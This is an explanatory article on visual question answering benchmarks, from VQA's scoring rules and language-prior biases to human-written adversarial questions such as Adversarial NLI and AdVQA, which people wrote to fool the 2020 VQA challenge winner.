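# Testing visual question answering models with questions people write to fool them

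## What visual question answering tests measured, and how well models scored by 2020

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image, asked in ordinary language. For example, if the image shows two cats and a television and the question is "How many cats are in the image?", the system should answer "2". The system receives only the image and the question, with no hint about which part of the image matters.

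Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task the form it still has. Earlier versions built questions from templates or limited answers to a set such as 16 colours and a list of objects. Agrawal and colleagues let people ask anything, from "How many bikes are there?" to "Does this person have 20/20 vision?". Even so, about 89% of the answers people gave were a single word, which a program can mark.

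### A dataset for an imaginary robot

The 204,721 photographs came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in view. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote three questions for each photograph. Such workers may write trivial questions because they want to earn as much as they can per minute, according to *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey of the practice. To get better questions, Agrawal and colleagues ran pilot studies in which they asked for questions that would be hard for a toddler, an alien or a smart robot. The robot version of the instructions produced the most varied and interesting questions.

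The final instructions therefore described a robot that could name objects, recognise scenes and read people's expressions. They continued, "Your task is to stump this smart robot!" The question had to be one that any human looking at the scene could answer easily.

Workers were asked to write questions that would stump a robot, but no system tried to answer the questions as they wrote, so nobody found out then whether a question was hard for a machine. The workers had to guess, and many guessed poorly. About 38% of the questions had "yes" or "no" answers, and "yes" was more common. The best model that Agrawal and colleagues built scored 58.16% on the workers' questions. A related model that read the question but never saw the image scored 50.39%. People answering without the image scored 40.81% on a different portion of the test set, so the model was apparently better than people at guessing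 the crowd's answers without seeing the image.

### Why the second version paired its images

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how a model could guess answers from the wording of the question. The answer is "tennis" for 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that says "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading the rest or looking at the image, scores 87% on them. This is because workers could see the image while they wrote the questions, and people ask about a clock tower, for example, when there is one in the picture. A model's language prior is its tendency to give the common answer for a type of question, whatever the image shows.

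To fix this, the same question had to have different answers for different images. Balancing the answers only across the whole dataset would still have left "Is there a clock" with the answer "yes" 98% of the time and "Is the man standing" with "no" 69% of the time. So Goyal and colleagues returned to Mechanical Turk and showed a worker each question with its image, its answer and the 24 most similar images in the collection. The worker had to pick one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. A model that ignores images gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong.

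The result was VQA v2, with about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Existing models did worse on it. Goyal and colleagues trained MCB, the winner of the first annual VQA challenge in 2016, on the old data. It scored 60.36% on the old test data and 54.22% on the balanced data, and its score on yes/no questions fell by almost eleven points. When two images shared a question, another model of the time answered correctly for both in only 13.5% of cases and gave both the same answer in 59.9%. Training on the balanced data changed those figures to 17.7% and 49.4%, a modest improvement.

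The workers found no suitable partner among the 24 images for 22% of the original questions. For example, it is hard to find a photograph of a banana that is not yellow. Some of the old regularities therefore survived, and a model without access to the images still scored 44.26% on the new test set. VQA v2 was also still a static benchmark, meaning that its questions and reference answers were fixed and its makers had not checked the new pairs against a current model's answers.

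### How an answer earns its score

Two people can look at the same sofa and call it "white" and "off-white". To allow for this, both versions of the dataset hold ten answers to every question, from ten different people, and a model's answer earns credit according to how many of them gave it:

accuracy = min(number of matching human answers / 3, 1)

Under the basic formula, a model's answer gets full marks if it matches the answers of at least three people. The official code applies this formula ten times, leaving out a different person's answer each time, and averages the results. The organisers did this so that people and models could be scored by the same rule, since a person can only be compared with the nine others who answered.

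Suppose that 2 of the 10 people said "tan" and the model also says "tan". In eight of the ten rounds, the person left out gave a different answer, so both matches remain and the score is 2/3. In the other two rounds, the person left out said "tan", so one match remains and the score is 1/3. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. The same arithmetic gives 0.3 for one match, 0.9 for three, and 1 for four or more. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) lists these values.

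Two answers match if they are identical after the code standardizes them by the rules in VQA's *Results Format Overview*. The code makes letters lowercase, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation. Synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers.

Jolly and colleagues object to several features of this metric, two of which affect how to interpret the scores. A model can get full marks for "yes" when more people said "no", as long as four said "yes". And when the ten people give many different answers, no reply can earn full marks, so even a perfect model cannot reach 100%. Disagreement is common, with all ten people agreeing on only 33% of VQA v2 questions. Gurari and Grauman (2017) examined over 450,000 questions from blind and sighted people and found that people agreed on the answers to about half of them. Some of the questions were ambiguous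 or a matter of taste, and others were hard, like counting donuts in a poor photograph.

### The climb from 2016 to 2020

Most of the competing models shared a design described in *Pythia v0.1* (2018), the paper behind the 2018 winner. One component turns the question into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the image. A third combines the two, typically with attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question. The last component picks an answer from a fixed list, usually a few thousand answers that were frequent in the training data. Progress came largely from better descriptions of the image. According to *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (2019), the 2016 winner divided the image into a regular grid, while the 2017 winner used an object detector to find regions worth describing. The 2017 team, led by Damien Teney and Peter Anderson,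 announced its win in the University of Adelaide's *We're number one in VQA 2.0* (2017).

The 2020 winner came from Facebook AI Research. Nguyen, Goswami and Chen (2020), in *MoVie*, had set out to improve counting. Existing models usually merged the question with a single summary of the whole image, which suits counting badly, because to count things one has to check every place where they might be. MoVie brings the question in at each location instead. If **v** is the vector of image features at one location, the module replaces it with

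**v** + W<sup>T</sup>(**v** ⊗ Δγ)

where Δγ is a vector that the module computes from the question, ⊗ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and W is a matrix of learned weights. The same image features thus come out differently for "how many kids" and "how many cars". Nguyen and colleagues attached this module to MCAN, the 2019 winner. Later papers write the combination as MoViE+MCAN, and it became the first VQA model that people set out to fool on a large scale.

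The challenge kept its test answers private and split the test questions into parts. Under the organisers' rules (VQA, 2020), teams debugged on test-dev, with up to ten submissions a day, while the public leaderboard used test-standard. The scores below are for test-standard. Goyal and colleagues measured the scores in the first two rows, and *Deep Modular Co-Attention Networks for Visual Question Answering* (2019) gives the 2018 result. The rest come from a leaderboard in *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The 2021 entry, AliceMind-MMU, is that paper's own system.

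| Entry | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no image | 44.26 | 67.01 | 31.55 | 27.37 |
| MCB (2016 winner, retrained on v2) | 62.27 | 78.82 | 38.28 | 53.36 |
| FAIR A-STAR (2018 winner) | 72.25 | 87.82 | 51.59 | 63.43 |
| MCAN (2019 winner) | 75.23 | 90.36 | 59.17 | 65.75 |
| MoVie with MCAN (2020 winner) | 76.29 | 90.81 | 61.53 | 67.04 |
| AliceMind-MMU (November 2021) | 81.26 | 93.55 | 72.01 | 72.67 |
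| Human agreement | 80.83 | 95.48 | 81.29 | 67.97 |

The 2020 winner scored 4.5 points below humans overall. It was less than one point behind on "other" questions, which cover things like colours, objects and places, but almost twenty points behind on number questions, even with a module for counting. Number questions make up only about an eighth of the test, so that deficit lowers the overall score by roughly two and a half points. Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, had already complained that scores on VQA datasets were inflated and depended mainly on the easier questions.

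Competition entries often combine many models (the 2018 winner used 30), and a single model of the same design usually scores somewhat lower. Nguyen and colleagues report 72.91% on test-dev for MCAN with their module. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the AdVQA collection, reports 73.56% for its copy of MoViE+MCAN, compared with human agreement of 80.78%.

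### What the human figure measures

The human score of 80.78 is an average of how well individual annotators match one another, not a careful person's score or an upper limit for models. Suppose ten people name the colour of a sofa, and seven say "white", two say "off-white" and one says "tan". When each is scored against the other nine, the seven get 1 each, the two get 1/3 each, and the last gets 0, for an average of about 0.77. A model that says "white" gets 1, which is above the human average even though arguably none of the ten people was wrong.

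A model can therefore beat the human score by learning which phrasing the crowd prefers, and training on hundreds of thousands of the crowd's answers is a good way to learn this. This probably accounts for part of AliceMind-MMU's lead on "other" questions. Yan and colleagues instead attribute the lead to their system's ability to identify dog breeds and motorcycle brands that ordinary annotators can't. Both explanations could be true. Yan and colleagues also sorted 1,000 validation questions by the ability each one requires. On the 74 that involve reading text in the image, the system that had just reached "human parity" scored 52.03%, while people scored 76.62%.

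Sheng and colleagues were right that scores on VQA v2 were close to human agreement, but they overstated the case in describing progress as a plateau, since the best score rose another five points between the 2020 challenge and the end of 2021. Once models had passed the human figure, further gains were hard to interpret. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) treat saturation as a recurring pattern in which high scores often mask basic weaknesses.

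Sheng and colleagues had a more direct reason to doubt that the task was nearly solved: they had used the models and seen them fail. Researchers were already discussing the idea of collecting such failures systematically. Douwe Kiela, who later co-wrote the AdVQA paper, gave a talk in June 2020 at VQA's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog Workshop*, where the organisers announced that year's winner. His talk covered Adversarial NLI, a language test that people had written to fool working models.

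### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In most of the machine-learning literature, algorithms generate adversarial examples. For images, the algorithm searches for a change to the pixels that is too slight for a person to notice but makes the model change its answer. For text, it alters a few characters or swaps a word for a near-synonym. The altered input means the same to a person as the original, and it would seldom occur by accident.

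To write a human-adversarial question, a person looks at an ordinary, unaltered photograph and asks something that a particular model answers wrongly. Any user might have asked the same question. Resistance to computed perturbations does not seem to carry over to these questions. Sheng and colleagues report that VILLA, a model whose training included such perturbations, did surprisingly poorly on AdVQA.

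Three models that Sheng and colleagues tested all counted the two cats in the photograph correctly. But when asked a human-adversarial question about the brand of the television, which is an LG, one answered "sony" and the other two answered "samsung".

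## How harder tests were made before 2021

Before anyone set out to fool VQA models on a large scale, researchers made harder tests by altering existing ones. They reshuffled, reworded or combined questions, or edited the photographs, and each change targeted a particular weakness. Meanwhile, people in language research had begun typing inputs into a working model and keeping the ones it got wrong.

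### Changing how often each answer is right

VQA v2 had weakened language priors by pairing images, but its training and test questions still came from the same pool, so a model that had learned the usual answers in training could still benefit from them in the test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* by splitting the questions differently. They grouped questions that had both the same opening words and the same answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went in the same group if both answers were "white". They then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set.

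VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors", reuses the photographs, questions and answers from the earlier VQA datasets. In the version made from VQA v2, about 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in the training questions. Only the frequency of the answers differs between training and test. In the version made from the first VQA dataset, for example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

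Every existing model that Agrawal and colleagues tested did much worse on the reshuffled data, though a model that uses the photograph should be able to handle it. MCB, the 2016 challenge winner, scored 59.71% on VQA v2 and 36.33% on the reshuffled version, after training on the corresponding training set each time. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

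VQA-CP became the standard test for methods meant to reduce reliance on language priors, and scores on it rose. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that the rise might mean little. Because of how VQA-CP grouped questions, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and the other way round. For example, if the "yes" answers to a type of question went into training, the "no" answers went into the test. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that reads only the first few words of a question, without seeing the image, and draws an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, while the best published methods in their comparison had reached 72.78% and 31.12%. On all other questions, with about 1,100 answers to draw from, it scored 0.02%.

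Researchers blocked an ordinary trained model from giving its highest-scoring answer, and its yes/no score on the VQA-CP test rose from 42.98% to 82.44%.

Published methods were less crude, but Teney and colleagues argued that many owed part of their gains to the same trick of discouraging whatever answer the training data favoured. Two habits hid the problem. VQA-CP has no validation set, so researchers tuned their models on the test set. And to check that a method did no harm on ordinary questions, they retrained the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, so they were in effect testing a different model. Teney and colleagues instead held back 8,000 VQA-CP training questions and tested the same trained model on those. On these questions, the ban on favourite answers cut the yes/no score from 79.45% to 44.12%.

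Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, kept the training data and changed only the scoring. Their test, GQA-OOD, uses GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from descriptions of real photographs. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) Within each narrow group of questions, such as those about the colour of roses, they reported accuracy separately for common and rare answers. An answer counts as rare if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group.

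Suppose a group has 100 questions, and the answer is "red" for 70, "white" for 15, "pink" for 10 and "blue" for 5. The average is 25 questions per answer, so the cut-off is 30, and everything except "red" is rare. Kervadec and colleagues used only lopsided groups, which they picked by normalised entropy:

−Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub> / log d

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answer i and d is the number of different answers. The value is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when there is only one answer. They kept groups with values below 0.9, such as the roses, which have a value of 0.66.

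The best model Kervadec and colleagues tested was LXMERT, which had trained on about nine million image-sentence pairs before training on GQA. It scored 57.7% on common answers and 49.8% on rare ones. This drop is much smaller than on VQA-CP and probably closer to what a user would see, since these answers are rare in ordinary photographs too. They also built a model that received a correct list of the objects in the scene instead of the photograph. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was, which suggests that models give the common answer mainly when they fail to recognize what is in the photograph.

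Results on GQA-OOD also supported the case against VQA-CP. Kervadec and colleagues took three methods that had done well on VQA-CP and applied them to a standard model. None improved its accuracy on rare answers. The method with the highest VQA-CP score in their comparison, 52.0%, cut that accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%.

### Rewording and combining questions

A user expects the same answer to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "Can one safely turn left?" In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019) used VQA-Rephrasings to test whether models answer such rewordings consistently. They sampled 40,504 questions from VQA v2 and had people reword each one three times, keeping the image, the meaning and the answer. Other people checked the 121,512 rewordings and sent back 1,320.

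Shah and colleagues scored models on whole groups of four wordings:

CS(k) = (sets of k wordings with every answer correct) / (all sets of k wordings)

If a model gets three of the four wordings right, CS(1) is 3/4. Three of the six possible pairs of wordings exclude the one it got wrong, so CS(2) is 1/2. CS(3) is 1/4 and CS(4) is 0. An answer counted as correct if it earned any credit under the usual VQA formula. Even by this generous standard, Pythia, the design behind the 2018 challenge winner, answered all four wordings correctly for only 39.49% of the questions. Under the usual formula, an older model, MUTAN, scored 59.08% on the original wordings and 46.87% on the new ones.

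An average over unrelated questions hides this weakness. A model that is right 60% of the time might answer the same 60% of questions correctly however they are phrased, or it might be right or wrong about the same fact depending on the phrasing.

In *VQA-LOL*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) took the yes/no questions on which all annotators agreed, about a fifth of the VQA dataset, and used a program to negate them or join them with "and" and "or". The images stayed the same, and the new answers followed from the old ones. For a photograph of a man without shoes at an open fridge with beer in it, the model LXMERT correctly answered "Is there beer?" and "Is the man wearing shoes?", but failed on "Is the man not wearing shoes and is there beer?". Over the whole validation set, it scored 86.65% on ordinary yes/no questions and 50.79% on the combinations, where guessing would give about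 50%.

Training on such combinations raised the score to 85.03%, so the earlier errors may have been largely due to a lack of similar questions in the training data. But when Gokhale and colleagues trained LXMERT on questions with at most one logical operation, it scored 83.95% on new questions of that kind and only 61.99% on questions with several.

Such rules can also produce wrong reference answers. In one example, a rule turns "Are all the men wearing ties?" into "Are all the men not wearing ties?" and reverses the answer. If two of three men wear ties, the right answer to both questions is "no". Such errors are probably too rare to explain a fall in accuracy to chance, but a person who looked at the picture would have caught them.

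### Checking the grounds for an answer

A model can also answer correctly for a bad reason. It may answer that a banana is ripe enough to eat, but then answer "green" when asked whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, collected such follow-up questions in a dataset called VQA-Introspect. They picked out VQA questions that need some knowledge or reasoning, about 13% of the VQA dataset, and asked trained workers to write sub-questions about what one would have to see in the image to answer them. The workers wrote about 238,000 sub-questions, and the images and main questions were left unchanged.

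Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether the sub-questions and their answers gave enough information to answer the main question by showing them to other workers without the image. A majority of the three workers got the main question right in 89.3% of cases, compared with 52% when they had neither the image nor the sub-questions.

Pythia answered 69.61% of the main questions correctly. When its main answer was right, it got the accompanying sub-question wrong 28.27% of the time. A correct answer to a hard question was therefore weak evidence that the model had identified the facts behind it. These errors do not prove that the main answers were guesses, since the model might have used something the workers did not mention, such as black spots on the peel, or identified the colour correctly but misinterpreted the sub-question.

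The remaining test edited the photographs and kept the questions unchanged. In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) used a neural network to erase an object and fill in the background. For IV-VQA ("invariant"), they erased small objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the answer should stay the same. For CV-VQA ("covariant"), they took counting questions and erased one of the objects to count, so the answer should fall by one.

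| Model | Accuracy on the original IV-VQA questions | Answer changed after an irrelevant object went | Count did not fall by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network without attention | 60.21% | 17.89% | 81.41% |
| Attention-based model (SAAA) | 70.26% | 7.85% | 78.44% |
| Modular model (SNMN) | 66.04% | 6.52% | 78.92% |

The most accurate model was not the one whose answers changed least when irrelevant objects were erased. Many of the changes were from wrong to right. In one photograph, models named the colour of a balloon correctly only after a pink umbrella was erased. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the erased object must have misled the model, because a random disturbance would almost never turn a wrong answer into the right one when there are 3,000 possible answers. The argument is weaker for yes/no questions, where switching from the wrong answer to the other one is enough to make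 it right.

The counting figures look worse than they are because they include questions that the model had already got wrong before the edit. The share that went from right to wrong was between 29% and 32%. Agarwal and colleagues had three people check 4,960 edited cases from IV-VQA in which at least one model had changed its answer. In 91% of them, all three agreed that the original answer still held. Most of these edits therefore had not spoiled the question, but a model could still have reacted to subtle marks that the editing left in the filled-in background.

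### Why these tests could find only what their designers suspected

Each of these tests changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, which makes a failure easy to interpret. If a model's score collapses after someone inserts "not" into the questions, negation is probably the cause. But someone had to think of testing negation first. None of these datasets would reveal that a model misreads the hands of a clock unless the old questions happened to include enough about clocks, and even then nobody would be looking for that error.

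Knowing the rule also helps people who build models. They can generate more examples by the same rule and train on them, as Gokhale and colleagues did openly, or they can benefit from the rule partly by accident, as happened with VQA-CP. The score then goes up, but it is hard to tell whether anything else has improved.

### Quiz writers against a machine

In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) objected on similar grounds to automatic methods for testing language models. A program that swaps words or rearranges a sentence produces only the kind of difficulty its rule allows. They turned instead to people who write questions for Quizbowl, a competition between American schools and universities. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that runs from obscure to easy, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

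As the writers typed, an interface showed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced the top one. In one example, a writer began a question about Brahms by mentioning Karl Ferdinand Pohl, whose name is in Brahms's Wikipedia article, and the top guess was immediately Brahms. The writer replaced the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, and the top guess changed to Chopin. Adding the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" changed it back to Brahms, so the writer put the title in German.

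Over two rounds, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 to fool a search engine that matched clues to stored text and 406 to fool a neural network. They could submit a question even if it failed to fool the model.

A model can fail a question simply because the question is bad or obscure. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of the new questions and 60 from a national high school championship to experienced players. The players correctly answered 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the championship questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They also interrupted earlier on the new questions, so these were, if anything, slightly easier for people.

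These questions were much harder for machines, including models the writers had not seen. One neural network that took no part in the collection scored 54.1% on ordinary questions and 32.4% on those written to fool the search engine. Transfer is the degree to which questions that fooled one model also fool models outside the collection. Here it went only one way, since questions written to fool a neural network were barely harder for the search engine. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar clue can lead a neural network to a wrong answer, while a search engine is mostly unaffected by clues it cannot match.

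In 2017, a leading system beat expert players 475 to 200 on regular questions. It later played a live match on the questions written to fool the search engine and lost 300 to 30 to a human team of about the same strength.

Researchers sorted the questions by what made them hard only afterwards, so nobody had to list the model's weaknesses in advance. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% involved paraphrase, 26% used clues that were new to the model, and 25% required several steps of reasoning, with some questions counted in more than one category. Others misled the model about the kind of answer required, such as an actor instead of a president.

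### Retraining the opponent

A model in the loop answers questions as people write them, and the questions it gets wrong are kept. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens as that model gets stronger. People wrote a total of 36,000 questions about passages of text, each with a phrase from the passage as its answer, and tried to fool one of three models, listed here from weakest to strongest: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

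Questions written to fool a weak model can also help train a stronger one. Bartolo and colleagues gathered questions that RoBERTa could not answer after standard training. Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weaker model, raised its score on the gathered questions to 39.9 out of 100, measured by the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself raised the score only slightly more, to 41.0.

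Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had already made retraining part of the collection itself. NLI is natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They ran the following cycle three times:

1. **Write.** A worker receives a passage and one of the three labels, and writes a statement that deserves the label but that the model will get wrong.
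2. **Predict.** The model labels the statement at once, and the worker sees how probable it considers each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it is wrong, the worker explains why the statement may have fooled it.
3. **Verify.** Two other people label the statement without relying on the model. If they both agree with the writer, the example stands. If they don't, a third person breaks the tie, and Nie and colleagues discard examples that remain in dispute.
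4. **Retrain.** The researchers set aside some of the verified errors as development and test sets. The other examples, including those the model got right, go into the training data for a new model.
5. **Repeat.** Writers face the new model with new passages.

For example, one worker read a passage about melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The worker had to write a definitely incorrect statement and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled it definitely correct. Two of three verifiers agreed with the worker, and the third chose "neither".

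In the first round, Nie and colleagues asked writers to fool BERT. In the second and third rounds, the target was a group of RoBERTa models, with one picked at random for each turn so that nobody could learn the quirks of a single model. The third round added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages used before. Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers for the test sets, because a model can learn a person's style.

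| Round | Statements | Model disagreed with writer | Error confirmed by others | Average tries | Average seconds per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,946 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 47,460 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3, all passages | 102,859 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 20,320 | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 |

In the second and third rounds, the people verifying the models' apparent errors rejected about half of them. Without this check, the models would have looked about twice as easy to fool as they were.

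Retraining helped with old failures, but writers could still find new ones. After training on the first round's data, RoBERTa scored 68.7% on that round's test but 19.3% on the next, which writers produced against models of the same kind. Guessing would score 33%, since there were three balanced labels. The model that writers are trying to fool scores low partly because the test consists of its confirmed errors, and researchers later disagreed about what scores on such tests mean. When trained on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on their respective tests.

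### The error rate as a measure of a model

The figures for confirmed errors suggest another way to judge a model, which does not need a fixed test at all. The validated error rate is the share of submitted questions that fooled the model in the loop, as confirmed by people other than the writer:

validated error rate = confirmed errors / all questions submitted to the model

The verified error rate is the percentage of submitted questions that the model gets wrong, counting only errors that people other than the writers confirm. If writers submit 100 questions and report that the model got 30 wrong, and other people confirm 18 of those errors, the rate is 18%. Nie and colleagues, who use this term, count statements instead of questions.

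*Dynabench* (2021) based an open-source web platform on how often people fool a model. People question current models over several rounds, and the answers are used both to collect data and to compare systems. One argument for the platform is that fixed tests saturate, the newer ones within a few years, whereas people can change their questions as a model improves. They should fool better models less often, and their success rate can be tracked over time.

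The confirmed error rate depends on the writers as well as the model. Nie and colleagues accept a lower rate as a sign of a better model only if the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult. Their own rounds did not quite meet that condition. The rate rose slightly from the second round to the third, although the model had improved, because the new kinds of passage were harder for it. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell. After the first round, they also raised the writers' pay and doubled the number of tries. Extra tries probably lower the rate somewhat, since writers use them on the passages where the model is hardest to fool.

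Comparing two models fairly requires giving comparable writers the same material, time, pay and number of attempts with each. This takes more labor than using a fixed test, which a new model can complete in hours without anyone writing a question. In the second round of Adversarial NLI, each confirmed error took almost six minutes of work on average.

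## The first large collection of questions that fooled a VQA model

In 2021, Sheng and colleagues adapted Nie and colleagues' approach from text to images. They had people question MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge, and collected the questions it got wrong. Their dataset, AdVQA, contains 46,807 of these questions. The instructions for the first VQA dataset had asked workers to stump an imaginary robot, but AdVQA's workers questioned a real model and saw its answers immediately.

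### Writing and checking the questions

The writers worked on Dynabench, a platform Meta AI announced in *Introducing Dynabench* (2020). They were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They first studied eleven examples of good and bad questions, then took a seven-question quiz. Sheng and colleagues explained the mistakes to anyone who failed and allowed a second try with different questions.

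Each writer saw a COCO photograph and typed a question about it. The model, MoViE+MCAN, answered, and the writer decided whether the answer was wrong. A magnifier helped writers see small details and probably encouraged questions about them. The job ended when the model gave a wrong answer or the writer had tried ten questions. Writers could also skip a photograph after three unsuccessful questions, which probably raised the model's error rate somewhat by letting them abandon the photographs it handled best. Writers received a bonus if two other people confirmed the error.

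To confirm that a question had fooled the model, two new workers looked at the photograph, the question and the model's answer. They judged whether the answer was correct and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image is necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because nobody needs a picture to answer it. "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the picture shows no people, or several people doing different things. When the two workers disagreed, a third broke the tie.

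Finally, ten people answered each surviving question, as in the earlier VQA datasets. They could also choose "unanswerable", which provided another way to catch bad questions. Sheng and colleagues mixed in questions with known answers and excluded anyone who failed three of these checks.

All the questions are in English, and the writers could see the pictures. Sheng and colleagues warn that blind people, who might benefit most from VQA, take different photographs and ask different questions about them.

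### How often people fooled the model

Sheng and colleagues posted a first version of AdVQA in June 2021. The version published later that year in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has almost three times as many questions.

| | June 2021 version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions submitted to the model | 75,669 | 208,932 |
| Writer claimed an error | 33,074 (43.7%) | 85,537 (40.9%) |
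| Other people confirmed the error | 28,522 (37.7%) | 75,571 (36.2%) |
| Questions in the dataset | 28,522 | 46,807 |
| Average tries per confirmed error | 5.25 | 5.33 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 226 seconds | 203 seconds |
| Median time per confirmed error | 167 seconds | 107 seconds |

The June version kept every confirmed error. For the conference version, Sheng and colleagues drew a random sample so that the most productive writers would not dominate. This sample has two questions for each of 5,000 validation photographs and one for each of 36,807 test photographs. The public release uses the same two groups of photographs, according to Hugging Face's *adVQA loading script*, and includes reference answers only for the validation questions.

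Validators confirmed 88% of the errors that writers claimed, whereas validators in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI rejected about half. People presumably agree more easily on whether an answer about an image is wrong than on what a paragraph implies.

The average of 5.33 tries is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. In the conference version, 208,932 questions produced 75,571 confirmed errors, or one for every 2.8 questions. At 5.33 tries each, those errors would have taken about 403,000 questions, almost twice the stated total. Any failed attempts would widen the gap, because they add questions without adding confirmed errors. The successful attempts would then have to average even fewer than 2.8 tries.

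Adversarial NLI does not have this problem. Nie and colleagues report an average of 5.7 tries per passage and a validated error rate of 9.52%, or one confirmed error for every 10.5 statements. The two figures are compatible because writers often used up their tries on a passage without producing a confirmed error.

Sheng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Their total may omit some of the questions that writers tried, or the same tries may have counted toward more than one success. If the writers did ask 403,000 questions, the validated error rate would be about 19%, not the headline 36%.

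Even 19% is twice the rate for Adversarial NLI. Sheng and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to fool models for VQA than for natural language inference. That seems right for these two projects, but it is weak evidence of which models were better. A language model choosing among three labels is more likely to be right by luck than a VQA model choosing among thousands of answers. The VQA writers could also ask anything about a photograph, whereas Nie and colleagues had each writer produce a statement that fit an assigned label.

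### How other models did on the same questions

Sheng and colleagues then gave the questions to models that had taken no part in the collection. Most of these models had learned from large sets of captioned photographs before training on VQA. M4C also receives the words that Rosetta, a text-recognition system, finds in the image, while BERT receives only the question. The table shows accuracy in percent on the test questions, with the VQA v2 scores from the conference version.

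| | VQA v2 | AdVQA, June 2021 | AdVQA, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agreement | 80.8 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the model in the loop | 73.6 | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 69.8 | 26.6 | 30.0 |
| UNITER (large) | 73.6 | 26.9 | 29.7 |
| VILLA (large) | 72.0 | 25.8 | 28.6 |
| VisualBERT | 70.4 | 28.7 | 32.0 |
| UniT | 64.3 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| ViLT | 62.3 | 27.1 | 31.0 |
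| M4C, trained on VQA v2 | 67.7 | 33.5 | 36.6 |
| M4C, trained only on text-reading datasets | 32.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| BERT (question only) | 43.6 | 26.9 | 30.2 |
| Commonest answer for each question type | – | 27.4 | 31.9 |

The models that take in both image and question but cannot read text scored between 25% and 29% on AdVQA in the June version and between 28% and 32% in the conference version. The models ranked differently on AdVQA than on VQA v2. UNITER had the highest VQA v2 score of the newly tested models, but it did worse on AdVQA than the version of M4C that had never trained on VQA v2 and scored only 32.9% on that dataset.

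Sheng and colleagues illustrate the drop with pairs of questions about the same picture. One picture shows a cat wearing a tie. VisualBERT, UniT and a similar model called ViLBERT all answered correctly that the cat does not look happy. Asked how many cartoon drawings are on the tie, they answered 1, 1 and 2, but the correct answer is 4. In another picture, all three recognised that a man is sitting on a wooden floor, but answered "yes" to "Did someone else take this picture?" The correct answer is "no", presumably because the man photographed himself.

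The last row of the table comes from a rule that ignores the image and everything about the question except its type. The answer is always "no" for yes/no questions, "2" for number questions and "unanswerable" for everything else. Sheng and colleagues tested ten models that use both image and question but cannot read text in the image. Seven of them scored below this rule in the conference version, and the other three beat it by less than 0.3 points.

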